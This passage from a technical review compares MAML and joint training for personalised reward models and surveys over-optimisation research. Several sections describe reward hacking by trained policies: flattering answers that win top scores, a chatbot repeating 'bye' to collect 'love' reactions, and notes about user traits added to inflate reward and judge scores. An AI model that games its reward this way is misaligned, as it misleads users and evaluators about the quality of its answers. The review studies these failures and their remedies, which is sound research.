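The two groups of benchmarks show very different patterns behind the averages. Among the less diverse benchmarks, pretraining won 20 tests and MAML won 19, often by a wide margin. MAML was far ahead on aircraft and birds, and pretraining on textures, flowers and abstract art. Among the diverse benchmarks, MAML won 18 tests, pretraining won 6, and 18 showed no clear difference, but nearly all the gaps were small. Many of these tests evaluated the same trained networks twice, with five and then ten adaptation steps, so they are not independent.

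The particular dataset therefore predicts the winner much better than the diversity coefficient does. The aircraft and texture datasets are both in the low-diversity group, yet different methods win on them by large margins. In the 2022 study, Miranda and colleagues also found the opposite trend when they generated artificial tasks from normal distributions: pretraining pulled ahead of MAML as the tasks became more diverse. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) agrees with the later result and argues that MAML makes better use of diverse image data. But until someone explains the result on artificial tasks, diversity alone is a poor reason to choose MAML.

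The 2023 study includes one language model, GPT-2 trained on web text, and finds no significant difference between MAML and pretraining. It also notes that MAML needs more memory and is harder to train, which matters more for large models. Pretraining is therefore the better choice when accuracy is equal.

### A better objective that is harder to optimise

Joint training sometimes beats MAML, even though MAML directly optimises the loss after adaptation, which is the loss users care about. Gao and Sener (2020) explain this in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* by separating two sources of error. The modelling error is the loss a method would reach with unlimited data and compute. The optimisation error is the extra loss that comes from having a limited budget of both. MAML has the lower modelling error, but joint training usually has the lower optimisation error.

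MAML is harder to optimise than joint training because it splits each task's data between the support and query sets, and because noise in the inner step adds noise to the outer gradient. The known guarantees for bringing the size of the gradient below ε require a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ for joint training and 1/ε⁶ for MAML. Under these guarantees, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 16 for joint training and by 64 for MAML.

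Gao and Sener also trained policies for simulated robots on eight collections of tasks, giving both methods the same number of simulated steps. Joint training did as well as MAML or better on five of them. Once MAML had enough data, it did better on the cheetah with different target speeds and on an arm with ten kinds of task. On the last collection, an arm with 45 kinds of task, neither method stayed ahead throughout training.

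In four of the eight collections, only the reward function varied, which makes them the closest to reward learning. Even in these, MAML wasn't reliably better for policies. It did better on the cheetah, but not on a two-legged robot with different target speeds or on an arm that had to reach different places or push objects to them.

In linear regression they could measure both errors exactly. With many tasks and many examples of each, MAML's starting point almost always gave the lower loss after adaptation. With few tasks or few examples of each, joint training often gave the lower loss, unless the tasks differed greatly in curvature. This agrees with the earlier example of two tasks, where a small support set removed most of MAML's advantage.

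This is only a partial defence of MAML, but it suggests that MAML may suit reward models better than policies, because reward-model training can reuse data. When a program labels the comparisons, as it did for Hejna and Sadigh's 1.5 million, the optimisation error should be small. Human comparisons are much scarcer, and if each person provides ten, splitting them into support and query sets leaves few in each.

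### Where the balance lies now

The image results from 2017 to 2023 are mostly of historical interest, because they used networks that learned everything from the training tasks, whereas today's reward models start from large language models. Nobody seems to have repeated the broad benchmark studies with such models in 2025 or 2026, so the most relevant recent evidence comes from the reward-model experiments. Cai and colleagues' method beat joint training by half a percentage point when both used the same embeddings. With 100 comparisons, MAML led by one to five points in three languages on Lin and colleagues' largest model.

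For a new reward model, joint training with careful fine-tuning is therefore the sensible first choice. It is cheaper, and a well-tuned version is the baseline that MAML has to beat. MAML is most worth trying when many earlier tasks are available, the same input deserves different rewards in different tasks, and each new task comes with perhaps ten to a hundred comparisons. The conditions below can pull in opposite directions, and the evidence for several of them comes from other fields:

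| Condition | Method it favours | Does the evidence come from reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| Few training tasks, or few examples of each | Joint training | No, from policies and linear regression |
| Training tasks that are nearly alike | Joint training, because it is cheaper and about as accurate | No, from images |
| Tasks that reward the same input differently | MAML or another method that adapts to each task | Partly; the lead on PRISM is half a point |
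| Inputs that reveal the task | MAML with a penalty against memorisation | No, from images |
| About 100 comparisons for the new task | MAML | Yes, but some joint-training baselines were weak |
| Tens of thousands of comparisons for the new task | Either, depending on the model | Yes, from languages |
| Many wrong labels | Short adaptation of few weights, from either starting point | Partly, from calculations and a test with four people |
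| A new task far from the training tasks | Joint training with longer fine-tuning, or random weights | Mostly from images and games; door closing is the one reward-model case |

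## Training a policy on an adapted reward model

Many experiments on personal reward models test only whether the model predicts held-out comparisons. Cai and colleagues, for instance, did not train policies on the rewards their method learned. But users interact only with the policy, and training on a reward model with high held-out accuracy can still produce a bad policy.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models for simulated agents that were trained on 52,326 comparisons and predicted held-out comparisons about as well as those in the training data. Policies trained on these reward models still earned very little true reward, yet the models gave them higher scores than policies trained on the true reward.

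### How a policy finds the errors

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. People find these answers worse than average, but the reward model gives them its highest scores. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the mistake lowers held-out accuracy by at most two percentage points.

In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 answers, the batch contains a flattering answer 63% of the time, and whenever it does, the chatbot keeps one. With 500 answers, this happens more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning also leads the chatbot to flattering answers, but gradually, by making highly scored answers more probable.

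Reward hacking occurs when a policy obtains a high predicted reward without the quality that the reward is supposed to measure. In over-optimisation, further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained partly to attract "love" reactions learned to say goodbye, because messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often received that reaction. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version, which sometimes repeated the word over and over.

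The errors also tend to grow during training because the reward model learned from an earlier policy's answers, and the new policy's answers become less like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates this with a very small reward network that was accurate on the first policy's outputs but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

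A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy doesn't measure how much the rewards differ. If a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, the gradient is a quarter of the difference in their rewards. The policy therefore learns a thousand times more slowly from a difference of 0.001 than from a difference of 1. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow for this reason, and that a less accurate one can work better. A very small inner step could cause this problem by giving a person's favourite answer only a slightly higher reward than the others.

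### Measured over-optimisation

Measuring true quality is expensive if people have to judge every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The predicted reward kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

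They measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy has not changed. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β all of the improvement has gone.

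Random noise alone would not make the gold score fall like this. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed, independent of the true reward and equal to it in variance, half of any predicted gain would be real, however far the optimisation went. The gold score can fall only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers, as with the flattery.

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write headlines in the style of particular users and measured how closely the words matched the user's own headline, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random candidate scored 0.376, but the candidate that a shared reward model ranked highest out of 30 scored only 0.316.

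### Rewards fitted to a handful of comparisons

Cai and colleagues warn that narrow personal feedback may make reward hacking worse. For example, the earlier user's five choices fitted both a preference for short answers and a dislike of bullet points. A reward model that learns only the preference for short answers might still predict most of this user's later choices, but a policy trained on it could end up giving one-word answers.

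Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the probability that any given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise the limit. If p is 0.01, M = 10 comparisons support a divergence of 0.18, roughly that of picking the better of two answers. A hundred comparisons support 1.1, and 300,000 support 8.7.

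This is too pessimistic for a meta-trained model because the theory treats every response's reward as independent, so it does not account for what the model learned from other people. Aouad and colleagues' experiments also started at 600 comparisons, used a large reward model as the judge, and did not train a policy. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable true reward grew roughly with √log M, although log M fitted almost as well.

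The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from Zhang and He. They trained a separate reward model for each user on part of that user's data, then used it to pick headlines. In this test a random pick scored about 0.128:

| Share of each user's data | Correlation with true score | Best of 5 | Best of 15 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.671 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.781 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
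| 50% | 0.887 | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 100% | 0.916 | – | – | 0.179 |

With a tenth of the data, most of the small gain disappeared as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 30. This is consistent with over-optimisation, but the differences are close to the noise level. The jump in the last row is also odd, given how little the correlation changed. These users had the longest histories in the dataset, and the reward models learned from numerical scores, not comparisons.

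*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether few-shot reward models are susceptible to known biases, with 80 training examples for each of six test sets. It tests which responses the models prefer, but not what a policy learns from them. Nobody seems to have measured how over-optimisation varies with the number of comparisons for a reward model adapted with MAML.

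### MetaRM

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, use an inner and an outer step for a different purpose, which is to keep a reward model useful as the policy drifts. They later published the method in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning* (2025). They had noticed that, as a policy trains, the reward model gives its answers to the same prompt increasingly similar scores. For k answers s₁ to sₖ, they measure the separation by

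J = (2/k²) Σ σ(|r(sᵢ) − r(sⱼ)|), summed over all pairs

Each update of the reward model's weights θ has two steps:

1. The inner step takes unlabelled answers from the current policy and increases their separation: θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
2. The outer step calculates the Bradley–Terry loss L on the original human comparisons at θ′, and applies the gradient to θ: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′).

This resembles first-order MAML, but MetaRM has no separate tasks, and its inner step uses no labels. The algorithm discards θ′ and keeps θ, so the finished reward model scores answers without adaptation. J measures only the size of the differences. A model that ranks all the new answers backwards by a wide margin still gets a high J, so only the old comparisons train the model to rank answers correctly.

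Dou and colleagues say that the outer step learns more from the comparisons that help to separate the new answers. For a reward that is linear in its weights, the published update does the reverse. When the two answers in a labelled pair have equal rewards, the loss normally scales the pair's gradient by 0.5. This factor drops to 0.27 if the inner step puts the preferred answer ahead by 1, and rises to 0.73 if it puts that answer behind by 1. The outer step therefore gives the most weight to the comparisons that the inner step has made worse. That should protect the old preferences, but it doesn't explain why θ itself would separate new answers better, so the support for MetaRM has to come from the experiments.

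Those experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. In each round, Dou and colleagues trained a reward model with MetaRM on the same human comparisons and the latest policy's answers, and then trained the policy on it. People compared the policy's answers to 100 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, with ties making up the rest:

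| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

The policy improved for three or four rounds without any new human labels. The adapted reward models gave new answers more widely spread scores than an ordinary reward model did, and were about as accurate on held-out comparisons.

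In its best round, the policy also beat one trained with ordinary RLHF, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. This comparison probably overstates MetaRM's advantage, because the ordinary policy appears to have had only one round of training. A fairer baseline would repeat the rounds with an ordinary reward model, to test whether the inner step helps or more reinforcement learning is enough to explain the gains.

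The win rate fell in the last round on all three tests. Each fall is small for a test of 100 prompts, but the win rate judged by GPT-4 fell in the same rounds. In dialogue, the predicted reward was still rising in round four, so MetaRM seems to delay over-optimisation without preventing it. Dou and colleagues still needed judgements from people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

### Does preference accuracy predict policy quality?

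Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this on researchers' own paper titles. The reward models learned to tell a researcher's real title from another researcher's title for a similar paper. They then guided a language model as it wrote a title for a new abstract, by adding a reward to the model's own score for each possible next token. The table shows results for the largest language model, with 7 billion weights. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the real title, here out of 100:

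| Method | Held-out accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Shared reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| GenARM, a shared model that scores each token | 83.9% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF, another personal model | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

LoRe was 19 points less accurate than the shared model, but the titles were equally good. Across four sizes of language model, the rank correlation between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15. Putting the user's past examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model at this size.

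Scores of 45.8 to 46.0 for such different reward models suggest that the rewards hardly influenced the wording. The problem may therefore be the decoding method, which uses a reward model to score unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues chose this method because they consider reinforcement learning for every user too resource-intensive, so their results don't show how a policy trained that way would behave.

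They also show why a reward model should not be used to evaluate its own policy. GenARM scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles had slightly lower ROUGE-1. On PRISM, their shared reward model was more accurate than every personal one, and LoRe's released code did not reproduce its published lead. That makes the less favourable of the two conflicting LoRe results described earlier more believable.

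Ma and colleagues used six general-purpose reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning with a small language model, then had a larger model judge the answers against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two random rankings of six models would agree at least as well as 0.37 about a quarter of the time, though Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor because two earlier benchmarks did worse. The reward models also received no information about the users, so the test provides little evidence about personal adaptation.

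Training on a personalised reward can produce a good policy. In five repeated evaluations, 8-billion-parameter policies trained with *P-GenRM* scored higher than 70-billion-parameter models. But this training can also fail in a way specific to personalisation. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits. The notes raised the reward considerably but barely improved the answers, and they also inflated the scores from the language model used as a judge. The researchers switched to a reward model that writes a critique before giving a score, which made adding these notes less effective.

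### Fresh comparisons and cautious scores

The most direct remedy is to ask the person about the policy's newer outputs, as Hejna and Sadigh do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. If a user will make only ten comparisons, it may be worth saving some until the policy has changed, but nobody seems to have tested how many to save.

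Retraining the reward model with more weight on the examples that the current policy is likely to produce can also make old comparisons more useful. In the small experiment on off-policy correction, this method brought the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds, while the policy stopped improving under ordinary training.

Another option is to score each answer with several reward models and trust the score less where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this for general reward models, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that ensembles still have blind spots that a policy can exploit. Bayesian MAML naturally provides such an ensemble for one person by sampling several adapted models, though they may all make the same mistakes.

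Zhang and He had more success using uncertainty during training. Their reward model predicts a variance σ² along with each score. The gradient for the score is the error divided by σ², so examples that the model can't predict have less effect on training. Across five writing tasks, the share of prompts on which the reward model tended to rank answers backwards fell from 25% to 6%. On the headline task, the best-of-30 score rose from 0.139 to 0.179, partly because of an extra loss term for ranking good answers. Penalising uncertain answers when choosing an answer didn't help, and a strong penalty reduced the score to 0.169.

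Training can also stop earlier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty limited the damage but did not give a better true reward for the same amount of drift. Choosing the stopping point is still hard with only ten comparisons.

### Shared safety limits

A reward model fitted to one person should not be the only safeguard against serious mistakes. Cai and colleagues suggest combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs, but they did not test this. Meta had already used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2, according to *SafeCRS* (2026).

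How the two models are combined makes a difference. If the policy maximises the personal reward minus a safety cost, an error of +5 in the personal reward outweighs a cost of 3. A constraint avoids this trade. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) formulates it as

maximise the user's expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ ζ

All users share a cost function, but each has a personal limit ζ. Since the cost also influences people's comparisons, a model could learn it from all users' data, which is far more than any one user supplies. The paper defines the safety consensus as the most permissive user's limit. If three users tolerate costs up to 1, 2 and 5, the consensus rules out only costs above 5, so one very tolerant user raises the shared limit.

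A shared limit also misses risks specific to individual users. *SafeCRS* gives the examples of horror films and non-halal food, which are harmless to most people but unsuitable for some because of their age, culture or past trauma. These users need a stricter limit, which the system has to learn from the same few comparisons or ask them for directly.
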